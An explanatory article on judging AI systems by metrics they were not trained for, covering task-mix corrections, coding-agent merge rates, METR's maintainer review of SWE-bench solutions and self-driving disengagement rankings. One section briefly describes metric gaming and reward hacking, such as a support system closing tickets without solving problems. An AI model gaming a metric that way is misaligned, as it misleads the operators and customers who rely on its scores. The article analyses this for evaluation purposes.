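# Deployment mismatch: when an AI system is judged by metrics it was not trained for

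## What deployment mismatch means

Deployment mismatch occurs when an AI system is used for work, or judged by a measure of success, that differs from what its training rewarded. This can make a capable system look bad. Suppose a developer trains a system for long research tasks, rewarding it only when expert graders accept a finished report, however many hours the report takes. A company then uses it for customer support alongside nine systems trained on short support conversations, and a manager ranks all ten by tickets closed per hour. The other nine average twelve tickets an hour, while the research system closes four.

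The ten systems form a fleet, which is a group of AI systems, or copies of one system, that share a pool of work and whose results the operator reports together. Tickets closed per hour is the fleet metric, the number the operator applies to every system in the fleet whatever its work. A system's training target is the tasks and the standard of success that its training rewarded. For the research system, that meant a report good enough for an expert. This is an ordinary arrangement, since operators need some common number and tickets per hour is easy to collect.

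### Four explanations of a low score

The simplest explanation for the four tickets is that the system is weak and does poor work even on the kinds of tasks its developer trained it for, with all its tools working. If so, the manager should replace it or the developer should improve it, because it would probably do poor work for another team too.

The system may instead have a harder task mix, which is the share of each type of task in the work it receives. For example, the ticketing software might send the research system every disputed invoice and leave the password resets to the others. In that case, the system can stay where it is, and the manager should fix the comparison. A stratified comparison compares systems separately within each type of task. A standardised rate is the success rate a system would have if its rates by task type applied to a common task mix. Both methods guard against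 misleading averages, since one system can do better than another on every type of task and still have a lower overall rate.

Deployment mismatch occurs when an AI system is given work, or judged by a metric, that falls outside its training target. The research system may never have learned to handle a short exchange with an impatient customer, in which case the mismatch is in the work. Or it may handle the exchange well but check each answer against three manuals before closing the ticket, because its training rewarded accuracy but not speed. In that case, the mismatch is in the metric. The company could move the system to research work, pay a developer to train it for support, or measure something other than speed, such as the share of customers who do not come back with the same problem. The right choice depends on what the company wants. If most customers need a fast answer, tickets per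 hour is a reasonable metric and the research system is the wrong choice for the job. Its low score is then good evidence that it was badly assigned, but doesn't reliably show what it could do elsewhere.

The last possibility is that someone configured the system wrongly, for example by not giving it access to the customer database or by setting a time limit that cuts it off halfway through an answer. The right decision is then to fix the fault, discard the old score and measure again.

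More than one of these explanations can hold at once. Mismatch is the one a vendor would most like its customer to accept, since it can excuse almost any bad result, so a claim of mismatch needs evidence other than the score. Operators can get such evidence from reference tasks, a fixed set drawn from the system's training target, which they run in the deployed setting to check that the system still works as built. If the research system fails its research tasks there, mismatch cannot fully explain its poor score.

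People may be too quick to conclude that a system is weak. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) studied how experienced professionals choose whom to admit or promote, using archival records and experiments. The professionals favored candidates from institutions with generous grades, and employees from forgiving business environments, over equally skilled rivals. They took high nominal performance as a sign of high ability and did not discount it for how easily it came. A manager who concludes that a system is incompetent because it handles four tickets an hour would be making the same mistake in reverse. However, the study concerned people judging people, and it is a guess that they judge software the same way.

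### Neighbouring ideas and older names

Machine-learning researchers have long worried about distribution shift, in which the inputs a system receives in use differ from the data it learned from. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes this in terms of a development population and a use population, which may not be alike. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives the example of models that diagnosed illness well from chest X-rays at one hospital. Some of the best of these models were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at a second hospital, but a high average there hid the failure. The task and the standard of success were the same at both hospitals, but the patients and their images were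 different.

Deployment mismatch can occur without any such change. If the research system has seen thousands of invoice questions in training and is now timed on the same questions, its inputs are familiar and only the standard is new. The two problems often occur together, because a new kind of work usually brings new inputs, and separating them is not always worthwhile. But the distinction does matter when choosing a remedy. More training data from the second hospital might help an X-ray model, whereas more invoice questions would not help a system whose training never rewarded speed.

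Gaming a metric is closer to the opposite failure, because it produces a score that overstates a system's ability, while mismatch produces one that understates it. A system games a metric when it raises the number without doing the work the number is meant to measure, as a support system would if it closed tickets without solving the customer's problem. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, this is usually called reward hacking. The same flaw in a metric can cause both failures. If one system in a fleet closes unsolved tickets and another spends an hour solving each one, ranking them by tickets closed per hour will overrate the first and underrate the second.

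"Deployment mismatch" is a description, not an established technical term. The nearest older idea is probably Suresh and Guttag's "deployment bias", which arises when people use or interpret a system inappropriately. Their separate category of "evaluation bias" includes performance metrics that do not suit the way people will use the model. However, Suresh and Guttag wanted to trace harm to the people a system affects, not to explain low scores for capable systems. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses a newer term, "use-case bias", for cases where makers design, train or evaluate a system for one use and others deploy or interpret it differently.

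Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, come nearest to the problem of ranking a fleet. They argue that people read operational data, which companies collect for monitoring or to satisfy a regulator, as if someone had designed it for comparing systems. They sort the resulting errors into four kinds:

- construct mismatch, where the event counted is not the capability claimed
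- exposure mismatch, where the count ignores how many chances each system had to fail
- domain mismatch, where the claim reaches beyond the conditions of the measurement
- capture and governance mismatch, where differences in who records events, and how, produce apparent differences in performance

They argue that the conditions of deployment are part of the claim, so calling a system "safer" means nothing until one has said where and for whom. The argument is about method, and it uses self-driving cars as a case study without proposing a new metric or ranking. None of the four kinds depends on what a system's training rewarded, and deployment mismatch adds that consideration.

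The word "mismatch" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines whether better predictions go with higher reward in systems that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and act on it. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) applies the phrase "objective mismatch" to language models trained on human preferences, whose developers assume, without proof, that a rising training reward means better results in later evaluation. This is closely related to deployment mismatch, but the gap is within development rather than between development and a job. Software engineers use "mismatch" even more broadly. In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), 36 per cent of the mismatches were wrong assumptions about the trained model and 16 per cent were about the computing environment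 where it runs; the problems also include ignorance of the business goals the model was supposed to serve. The "training-inference mismatch" in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) refers to small numerical differences between the software that trains a model and the software that runs it. The paper calls one consequence a "deployment gap", but this is unrelated to the choice of job or metric.

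Most of the tools for handling task mix come from two older disciplines. One is medicine, which has long dealt with the problem under the name of case mix. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, a study of Dutch hospital figures, explains that a hospital that admits older patients and performs more high-risk procedures will probably record more deaths than its neighbour. Crude mortality therefore mixes the hospital's performance with its patients' condition. Standardisation is the usual correction, but it has practical limits. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) used data on 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals and a model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. With so many combinations, applying each hospital's own rates to a common mix was considered practically impossible, while the common alternative, which compares a hospital's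 deaths with the number expected for its own patients, can produce unfair comparisons. The paper's solution was to estimate each patient's risk, sort patients into risk categories, and take a weighted sum of each hospital's rates across those categories. An operator with hundreds of ticket types and few tickets in each would face much the same difficulty.

Standardising a metric does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where psychologists needed tests for things such as personality that nobody can verify directly. The paper applies it to benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which developers score language models, and gives "reasoning" as an example of an ability too abstract to read directly from a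 score. "Good at support" is nearly as abstract. Tickets per hour has more construct validity as a measure of pace than as a measure of help.

### How far development and real work diverge

This would matter little if developers trained and tested systems on the work employers then gave them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks in environments such as a browser or desktop. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks. They used GPT-5, a language model, to match each sampled task to occupations and work activities in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do at work. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten. The researchers could then compare the distribution of benchmark tasks with employment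 and pay across 1,016 US occupations.

Benchmark tasks are distributed very differently from US employment. They cluster in computing and mathematics, mostly in programming, though computing and mathematics together account for only 7.6 per cent of US employment. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, a news report that reads further values off the study's charts, puts the number of examples in that field at 8,622. That would be about 45 per cent of the 19,179 examples Wang and colleagues count in all, a total that presumably exceeds the sample because one task can belong to several fields. Office and administrative support employs 18.2 million people, compared with 5.2 million in computing.

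The study found that benchmarks neglect some fields even though most of their work is digital rather than physical. The researchers estimate that 88 per cent of management work is digital, but management supplies 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70 per cent digital and supplies 0.3 per cent, and architecture and engineering is 71 per cent digital and supplies 0.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to benchmark builders favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check.

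Skills show a similar pattern. The benchmarks mostly test two activities, getting information and working with computers, and barely test interaction with other people. The study gives the two activities 3.1 and 2.4 per cent of employment, which sum to 5.5 per cent, but it also gives their total as less than 5 per cent. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion. A high score on these benchmarks is little evidence of how an agent would deal with an angry customer.

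However, the study measures benchmarks, which are only a proxy for development. Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks shape what developers train agents to do. This is plausible, but counting public benchmarks can't show what a lab trains on in private. They also acknowledge that skill in software may carry over to other fields. Much current use is also in software engineering, where benchmarks are most concentrated. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's own systems, and software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through its public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The risk of mismatch lies in the remaining activity, perhaps half of the total, and it should grow as companies use agents for new kinds of work.

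A benchmark can also cover the right occupation and still leave out much of the job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews three benchmarks of paid digital work other than coding: the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, GDPval from OpenAI, and APEX-Agents from the company Mercor.

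| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a human | Material supplied | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | 4% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | Much irrelevant material as well | 30% |

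The benchmarks use different grading methods, so their scores can't be compared directly across rows. In all of them, the system gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in one set of outputs. Nobody changes their mind halfway through or sends back a draft, and there is no company policy to take into account. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but mainly for systems that assist with isolated tasks, and they do not think high scores would imply the automation of whole jobs. An employer who gives a high-scoring system a job full of half-stated requests is relying on an ability that the benchmarks did not test.

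Brand and Burnham's review also contains a real example of bad configuration. In the first runs of the Remote Labor Index, the systems had one hour in total for projects that took freelancers 29 hours on average, and their computers had little of the relevant software. The benchmark's developers later extended the time limit and installed more programs. Under these improved conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4 per cent, so the original set-up probably does not explain most of the shortfall. But the result does not prove that the systems are weak, because Brand and Burnham still consider the tools a poor fit. Photoshop, for example, does not run on the Linux desktop that the test provides.

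## Coding agents compared by merged pull requests

Software engineering is the largest known use of AI agents, and in open-source projects the work leaves a public record. A project's code and its history make up a repository, and many public repositories are on the website GitHub. A programmer who wants to change a project usually edits a copy of its code and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the edits to the original. The project's maintainers, who look after the repository, review the request and may ask for revisions. They then merge it, which makes the edits part of the project, or close it without merging.

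Coding agents now open pull requests as well. In an example from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), someone assigned a reported problem to the agent GitHub Copilot. Copilot wrote a patch, opened a pull request with a description of the change, and revised the patch after a human reviewer commented.

The merge rate, which some studies call the acceptance rate, is the share of an agent's pull requests that are merged. It is a convenient fleet metric because GitHub records every merge and anyone can calculate it for every agent. Like tickets closed per hour, though, it doesn't account for what each agent had to do.

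### Five agents in one dataset

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset Li and colleagues assembled. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Five agents wrote them: OpenAI Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, and Anthropic's Claude Code. Most studies use a smaller set of 33,596 requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to repositories that interest them. Li and colleagues also collected reviews, comments and code changes for this set, and used a language model to label each request by type of task, such as a new feature, a bug fix or documentation.

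The five agents are a fleet only in a loose sense, because no single operator ran them. Thousands of developers each chose which agent to use and what to ask it to do. A company running five agents on one queue would at least know who had assigned the work.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports merge rates for all 33,596 requests. Codex had the highest rate at 82.6 per cent, followed by Cursor at 65.2, Claude Code at 59.0, Devin at 53.8 and Copilot at 43.0. Merge rates also varied by type of task. Across all five agents, 84 per cent of documentation requests were merged, compared with 64 per cent of bug fixes, so an agent that received mostly bug fixes would start at a disadvantage. Someone choosing an agent by overall merge rate alone would miss this difference and probably dismiss Devin and Copilot as weak.

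### How task mix can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, agent A is better than agent B at both documentation and new features, but it gets mostly features, which are harder. Its overall merge rate could therefore be lower than B's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on documentation | 90% | 85% |
| Success rate on features | 70% | 60% |
| Share of documentation in its work | 10% | 80% |
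| Share of features in its work | 90% | 20% |
| Overall success rate | 72% | 80% |
| Standardised rate, half documentation and half features | 80% | 72.5% |

A's overall rate is 10 per cent of 90 plus 90 per cent of 70, or 72. B's is 80 per cent of 85 plus 20 per cent of 60, or 80. So B has the higher overall rate even though A is better at each type of task. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it can occur whenever the systems being compared have different task mixes.

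Standardised rates remove the reversal. On an even split of the two task types, A scores 80 per cent and B scores 72.5 per cent. A would score higher on any mix applied to both agents, because it leads on both types. If each agent led on one type, the result would depend on the mix, and a buyer should use the mix of work it expects to have.

An operator may also want to know how much of a gap comes from the mix. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa devised a way to split the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the rates and a part due to the mix. If r is an agent's success rate on a type of task and s is that type's share of the agent's work, then, summing over all types:

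gap = sum of (rA − rB) × (sA + sB) ÷ 2, plus sum of (sA − sB) × (rA + rB) ÷ 2

The first sum weights each difference in success rate by the average of the two shares. A leads by 5 points on documentation, which has an average share of 45 per cent, and by 10 points on features, which have an average share of 55 per cent, so its higher success rates contribute 2.25 + 5.5 = 7.75 points. The second sum weights each difference in share by the average success rate. A's share of documentation is 70 points lower, at an average success rate of 87.5 per cent, and its share of features is 70 points higher, at an average of 65 per cent, so its harder mix of work contributes −61.25 + 45.5 = −15.75 points. The two sums add up to A's 8-point deficit.

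The decomposition attributes everything the task labels don't capture to the rates. If A's bug fixes were harder than B's, for example, A would appear less capable than it is.

### Task mix does not explain Devin's deficit

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, tested whether something similar had happened with the real agents. Of the 33,596 requests, they kept the 7,156 that were closed, belonged to a repository with a permissive licence (MIT or Apache-2.0), and had at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator. Codex had the highest overall merge rate, at 77.9 per cent, and Devin the lowest, at 61.6 per cent.

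Merge rates varied widely by task type, from 84.0 per cent for routine chores to 55.4 per cent for performance improvements. The rate was 82.1 per cent for documentation and 66.1 per cent for features. The mix of tasks also differed between agents. Bug fixes made up 41.6 per cent of Copilot's pull requests, a larger share than for any other agent, while features made up 52.5 per cent of Claude Code's. The conditions for Simpson's paradox were therefore present.

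But Devin still had a lower merge rate after Pinna and colleagues separated pull requests by task type. For example, 45.6 per cent of its bug fixes were merged, compared with 83.0 per cent of Codex's. They call task type a dominant factor because the gap between task types is larger than the gap between agents for most tasks. For bug fixes, however, the 37-point difference between Codex and Devin exceeds the 29-point difference between chores and performance work.

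Devin did better than Codex on one type of task, writing tests, with 64.7 per cent against 59.6. This is weak evidence that Devin is especially good at writing tests, because the difference was not statistically significant and reverses in the unfiltered data. For that data, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports merge rates on tests of 84 per cent for Codex and 50 per cent for Devin.

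Few of the other differences were significant either. Pinna and colleagues ran 64 comparisons between pairs of agents within a type of task. With that many, about three would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the agents were identical, so they required a p-value below 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. Only six comparisons passed, five on bug fixes and one on features. Devin lost four of the six, to Codex, Copilot and Cursor on fixes and to Codex on features. The agents may still differ in the other 58, since some involved very few pull requests.

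Rahman and colleagues published counts from which standardised rates can be calculated for the unfiltered set. If Devin kept its rate for each task but had Codex's task mix, its overall rate would be 53.8 per cent, the same as its actual rate. Codex's rate on Devin's mix would be 82.8 per cent, against an actual 82.6. The rates barely change because the two agents had similar work, with features and fixes making up 65 per cent of Devin's requests and 66 per cent of Codex's. In the Kitagawa decomposition, task mix therefore accounts for less than a tenth of a point of their 29-point gap. Copilot had many bug fixes, but task mix does not explain its gap with Codex either, since its rate on Codex's mix would be about 42.6 per cent, slightly below its actual rate.

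Timing explains some of the gap. Devin's requests begin in December 2024 and Codex's in May 2025, so Devin's average includes months with no Codex data. Devin's merge rate also rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week, although the weekly figures varied a lot. When Pinna and colleagues looked only at the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active, Devin's rate rose to 68.0 per cent and Codex's to 79.9, which cut the gap from 16 points to 12. They could not tell whether Devin improved because of better models, more experienced users or a change in its tasks. Easier types of task were probably not the reason, because the share of features in Devin's work grew by almost 10 points between its early and late periods.

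### Copilot's rate depends on which requests count

Copilot has the lowest merge rate in the unfiltered data, at 43.0 per cent, but its rate in Pinna and colleagues' filtered set is 68.0 per cent, well above Devin's. The merge rate of the requests that the filter removed can also be calculated by subtraction from the two sets of published figures.

| Agent | All requests | Merge rate | Requests kept by the filter | Merge rate | Merge rate of those removed |
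|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 2,002 | 77.9% | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 569 | 74.5% | 60% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 139 | 71.9% | 53% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 2,252 | 61.6% | 47% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 2,194 | 68.0% | 23% |

The filter removed mostly unsuccessful pull requests from Copilot's record and mostly successful ones from Codex's. None of the studies tests why, but the filter's rules suggest two reasons.

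The unfiltered merge rate counts requests that were still open as failures. Russo (2026) points out in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that the last merge or closure in the data came less than four hours after the last request was opened, so a request from the final week might have been merged after the data ends. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) excludes open requests as "still under development", while *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) puts them in a separate category.

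The number of open requests seems too small to explain the whole change. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, 1,497 of them rejected. Rahman and colleagues count 3,768 for the same four agents. The other 543 were probably still open, and leaving them out raises the four agents' combined merge rate on fixes from about 46 to 54 per cent. Even if all 543 were Copilot's, leaving them out would raise its merge rate on fixes only from 42 to about 58 per cent, still well short of 68, although fixes may not be typical of its other work.

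The other likely reason is the requirement for an outside review or comment. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected requests and found that 228 had closed without meaningful human attention. Requiring a comment excludes many such requests, which raises an agent's merge rate. For Codex, the rule mostly excludes merged requests. Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2 per cent of its requests received no review comments, and most of its requests were still merged.

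The rule also affects the agents unequally because they use GitHub differently. Russo explains that Copilot and Devin open requests from their own accounts, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. If that developer comments on a Copilot request, the comment comes from someone other than the creator and the request can pass the filter, but the same developer's comment on a Codex request would not count. This may partly explain why the filter kept 44 per cent of Copilot's requests and only 9 per cent of Codex's.

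The way people start the agents could also affect the unfiltered rates. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign a reported problem to Copilot, which then writes the code and opens the pull request. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly from their own tools. A developer could therefore discard a bad attempt by Codex before anyone else saw it, while a bad attempt by Copilot would already be a public pull request. If developers often do this, the merge rate understates Copilot's ability relative to Codex's. The dataset doesn't record discarded attempts, so it can't show how often this happens.

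Both of Copilot's merge rates are correct, but they cover different sets of requests. About 43 per cent of all its requests had been merged by the cut-off, compared with 68 per cent of the closed requests that someone else had commented on. A company that wants to know how much usable code it gets for each task it assigns should use the first rate, measured after every request has had enough time to finish.

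Merge rates differ again in other samples. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), the first paper on AIDev, reported rates of 64 per cent for Codex, 49 for Devin and 35 for Copilot. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) kept only closed requests in repositories with at least 500 stars and found that 61 per cent were merged, compared with 71 per cent in the full set, even though the full set counts open requests as failures. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 475 of 567 agent requests were merged, or 83.8 per cent, against 91.0 per cent of human ones. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the agent was Claude Code, and the human requests came from the same authors and projects. Claude Code's merge rate is therefore 59, 72 or 84 per cent, depending on which requests the researchers count.

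### The repository matters as well

A more recent study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), used AIDev to find popular Python repositories and then collected their pull requests up to 20 November 2025. In repositories where an agent had opened at least two requests, 90.7 per cent of Codex's requests were merged, compared with 79.1 per cent of Claude Code's.

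Some projects merge almost everything and others are strict, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that gives each repository its own baseline and estimates how likely each agent's requests are to merge in a typical one. This reversed the order. Claude Code's estimated rate was 84.3 per cent, followed by Codex with 73.5, Cursor with 63.9, Copilot with 59.6 and Devin with 43.0. Codex's fall of 17 points suggests that many of its requests went to repositories that merge nearly everything.

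Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe Claude Code's acceptance rate as superior. In their tests, it was significantly higher than the rates for Copilot, Cursor and Devin, but its lead over Codex was not statistically significant. Their statistical model included only 191 pull requests by Claude Code, from 22 repositories, and did not account for task type, so a difference in task mix could affect the result.

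Russo's study shows how hard it is to separate an agent's performance from the effect of the repository it works in. Of 392 repositories with at least ten pull requests from agents, 285 had requests from only one of the five agents. If such a repository rejects most of them, its records cannot show whether the agent is poor or the maintainers are strict. Only the other 107, which had requests from more than one agent, could in principle provide a direct comparison.

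Russo also measured how much repositories differ in the time they take to merge or close a request. If one repository takes 1, 2 and 4 hours to deal with three requests and another takes 20, 40 and 80, the times vary within each repository, but most of the variation is between the two. In Russo's data, about two-fifths of the variation in waiting times for agents' requests was between repositories, even after accounting for the size and type of the request, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language, size and age. Repositories also differed more in how often they rejected agents' requests than in how often they rejected human ones. Pinna and colleagues did not model the repository, which they acknowledge could make some of their differences look more significant than they are.

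Devin therefore trails Codex in one study that separates tasks by type and in another that adjusts for the repository, though neither study does both. This makes it more plausible that Devin is actually the weaker agent. But two bug fixes in the same repository can differ greatly in difficulty, and Devin's users may have assigned different problems than Codex's users did. None of the studies reports what the agents were trained to do well or how users configured them, so mismatch and bad configuration remain possible explanations, with no direct evidence for either.

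All of these pull requests date from late 2024 to November 2025. The companies have since released newer models, so the merge rates are not a ranking of the agents now available.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

A change of standard could lower every agent's score, whatever its task mix. Automated tests, short programs that check whether a project's code behaves as it should, are a convenient reward in training because a computer can run them many thousands of times without a human reviewer. They are also the standard in the benchmark SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real problem from a GitHub repository and counts it as solved if hidden tests pass. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version, to show progress. Maintainers want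 code to work, but they also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and not break something else.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference directly in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the repositories in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests and decide whether they would merge each one. The sample covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and five language models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only solutions that had passed the tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejections.

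Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without revealing the source of any request. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

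The gap appeared in all three repositories, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It also greatly affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but maintainers approved its work half the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes. The gap may also have been widening as models improved, but METR considers the evidence weak because the result changes with the choice of models.

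Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a project's tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is equally good. METR had maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution to only one of those problems. The sample was small and not deliberately random, but in these three repositories the tests seem to have been too lenient much more often than too strict.

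Mismatch explains only part of the gap. Maintainers rejected some pull requests for poor style or failure to follow the project's standards, as one would expect from a system whose training rewarded passing tests and little else. They rejected others because the code broke another part of the project or did not solve the problem. In those cases the tests had missed a plain error, and the maintainers' lower score was more accurate.

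The task was also harder than ordinary work because each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with code quality, and it does not claim that the models lacked the ability to satisfy a maintainer. However, METR made the task easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they might normally have required. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they would usually run. Some may have recognised the human solutions, which were already in their projects. If so, the 68 per cent baseline may be too high, and the adjusted gap too large.

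Merges on GitHub differ from the judgements of METR's maintainers. Russo found that 57.7 per cent of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev were merged within six minutes of opening, which leaves little time for careful review. The person who merges may often be the developer who launched the agent. The merge rate is therefore of limited validity as a measure of code quality. Rahman and colleagues used an automated classifier to judge whether agents' commit messages, the notes attached to each set of edits, explained both what had changed and why. Codex had the highest merge rate but the worst messages, with an average of 32 per cent rated good across task types, compared with 68 per cent for Claude Code.

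Pull requests are also sometimes rejected for reasons other than the quality of their code. Of the 600 rejected requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined, 142 duplicated work in another request, and a few had titles such as "testing DO NOT MERGE". Only 19 were rejected mainly because the implementation was incorrect, although another 99 failed automated builds or tests.

METR's results suggest that judging code by maintainers' decisions instead of tests lowers some models' scores more than others, which could explain why Devin trails Codex. GPT-5 could handle slightly longer tasks than Claude Opus 4 when judged by tests (39 minutes against 35), but shorter ones when judged by maintainers (2 minutes against 4). These time estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench problems are of similar length. METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.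 Checking whether Devin has the same problem would require running it and Codex on the same tasks and having both tests and maintainers judge the results.

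## Self-driving test fleets compared by disengagements

For years, news outlets ranked companies that test self-driving cars by how often a human had to take over from the car, even though each company chooses its own streets. Two coding agents, by contrast, can attempt the same task in the same repository.

California's regulations call such a takeover a disengagement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives the legal definition as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate control. In a car without a driver, it means shutting the technology off for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

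The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that companies with a permit to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads have had to report their disengagements every year since 2014. The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and cars with only the lower levels of automation. They also leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. The amount of driving left out for this reason grew as robotaxi services did. The Assembly paper puts Waymo's driving between 2023 and September 2025 at 61.5 million miles, 32.3 million of them with passengers, while all the companies with testing permits together drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

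According to Claims Journal, disengagement reports were the only standardised public measure of self-driving technology in the United States in 2020. Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gave a simple metric for its fleet.

### The 2019 ranking

The Robot Report (2020) published the figures for the year to 30 November 2019. The Chinese company Baidu came first, ahead of Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) and Cruise (then a General Motors subsidiary). The start-up AutoX was fourth. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

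| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,200 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,100 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 | 9,600 to 15,700 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 10,685 | 3,700 to 51,800 |

These are Poisson intervals, which assume that disengagements happen independently and at a steady average rate. Baidu's six disengagements are compatible with an expected number from about 2.2 to 13.1. Dividing Baidu's miles by those numbers gives the range in the table, which includes Waymo's figure. A fleet with Waymo's rate would average about eight disengagements over Baidu's distance, and would record six or fewer about 29 per cent of the time. Three more disengagements would have put Baidu behind both Waymo and Cruise.

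The true uncertainty may be wider because, as TechNode reports, Baidu's miles came from only four cars. If those cars shared a fault, their disengagements would not be independent.

But chance can't explain Baidu's improvement over the previous year. In 2018 it averaged 206 miles per disengagement, and a year later it averaged almost 88 times that. The cars may have become much better, but Baidu may also have moved to easier routes or counted disengagements differently, and the totals don't show which of these happened.

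### Routes, counting rules and the purpose of testing

Suppose a car averages one disengagement every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban streets and one every 5,000 miles downtown. A company that drives it 90 per cent of the time in the suburbs will report about 15,400 miles per disengagement. A company that drives the same car 90 per cent of the time downtown will report about 5,400. A standardised rate, like those calculated for the coding agents, would remove the difference, but it requires each company's miles by type of road, which the published totals don't include.

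Testing in simple traffic may have helped Baidu's disengagement figures. Two anonymous industry insiders told TechNode that Baidu tested mostly in Sunnyvale, in very simple traffic, whereas Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco. Baidu replied that it tested in "diverse conditions", including urban roads with pedestrians and traffic lights. Its report did not give the test locations, so readers could not check either account. Baidu also denied testing on interstate highways, and TechNode withdrew its earlier statement that it had.

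Companies also had their own rules for when a driver should take over. In Chiu's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?*, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid calls the metric "essentially worthless", partly for this reason. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog 4brad, distinguishes between interventions that prevent a collision or a breach of the law and precautionary ones, where the driver only fears that something will go wrong. The legal definition covers takeovers that safety "requires", and the company has to judge which ones qualify.

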